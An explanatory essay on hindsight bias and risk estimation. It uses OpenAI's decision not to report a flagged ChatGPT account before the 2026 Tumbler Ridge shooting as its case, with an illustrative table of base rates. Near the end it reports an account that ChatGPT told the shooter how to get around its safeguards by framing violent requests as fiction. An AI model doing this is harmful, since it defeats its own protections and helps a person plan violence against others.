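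Hindsight matters when a court has to decide whether someone was careless. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and asked others, after a flood, whether the city had been negligent in not paying for it. People in the first group concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most people in the second group concluded that the city had been negligent.

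Raising an estimate after a flood can be reasonable, because the flood is evidence. By Bayes' rule, people in a city that has just flooded should think future floods somewhat more likely. But it is a mistake to judge people's earlier decisions by evidence they didn't have. A fair reviewer would ask what they knew at the time, what probability that supported, and whether they acted sensibly on it.

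A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that then happens may have been wrong or unlucky. The event favours a rival who said 10% by a factor of ten, but if it hadn't happened, that would have favoured the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. A long record is more useful. If his forecasts are right, about one in 100 unrelated events to which he gave 1% should happen. Three or more would happen about 8% of the time, but five or more only about 0.3%.

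Predictions written down before the event help with both problems. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard University's Belfer Center, includes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. After an attack, readers could compare these predictions with the facts without relying on anyone's memory of what had seemed likely, though they would still have only one attack to judge by.

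### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The shooter killed their mother and half-brother first, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed that in June 2025 it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to the shooter. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that the company had considered referring the account to the police but decided against it.

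Much of what is known about that decision comes from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that an automated system flagged descriptions of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's standard for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said the account did not meet that standard. It also said it tries to avoid reporting too many people, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

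It is hard to read this without feeling that OpenAI should have called. Whether the decision not to call was wrong at the time depends partly on how selective the flag was. Suppose one user in a million will commit a mass shooting within a year, and the system flags half of those people.

| Share of harmless users flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Risk for a flagged user | Harmless people flagged for each shooter |
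|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.005% | about 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | about 200 |

With the more selective system, the threshold formula would support a referral if missing a mass shooting is at least 200 times as bad as a needless police visit, and most people would surely say it is. With the less selective system, the police would have to visit about 20,000 harmless people for each shooter, which is much harder to defend. These numbers are invented. A real assessment would require data on how many similar accounts OpenAI had flagged and what their owners later did.

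There was also evidence besides the flag. The employees had read the conversations, and if a dozen of them were worried enough to debate calling the police, criticism based on their concern can't be dismissed as hindsight, because they had it before the shooting. Castanet also reports that police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and that the shooter had used the gaming platform Roblox to create a simulation of a massacre in a shopping mall. Nobody seems to have had all of this information. Combined, it would have supported a higher estimate than any one part, but a lower one than multiplying the likelihood ratios would suggest, because all of it could have reflected the same troubled state of mind.

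OpenAI's standard has its own problem because it depends on whether the harm is imminent. The shooting took place about eight months after the company banned the account. Even a correct estimate that the user had a 5% chance of killing someone within the year might not have met a test for danger in the next few days. The time period matters as much in a risk standard as in a risk estimate, and a company that wants to prevent attacks like this would need a standard that covers a longer period.

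In September 2026, Mother Jones published an account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT. The magazine reported that the chatbot had explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction (Winnipeg Free Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). It did not describe its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers the Canadian government's response, and *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits.

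If the account is accurate, it is important evidence about whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack. It is relevant to the June 2025 decision only to the extent that OpenAI's staff had seen those conversations by then or could reasonably have looked for them. A court hearing the lawsuits will have to establish the dates, because jurors who read everything at once will find it hard to remember which parts the company knew at the time.
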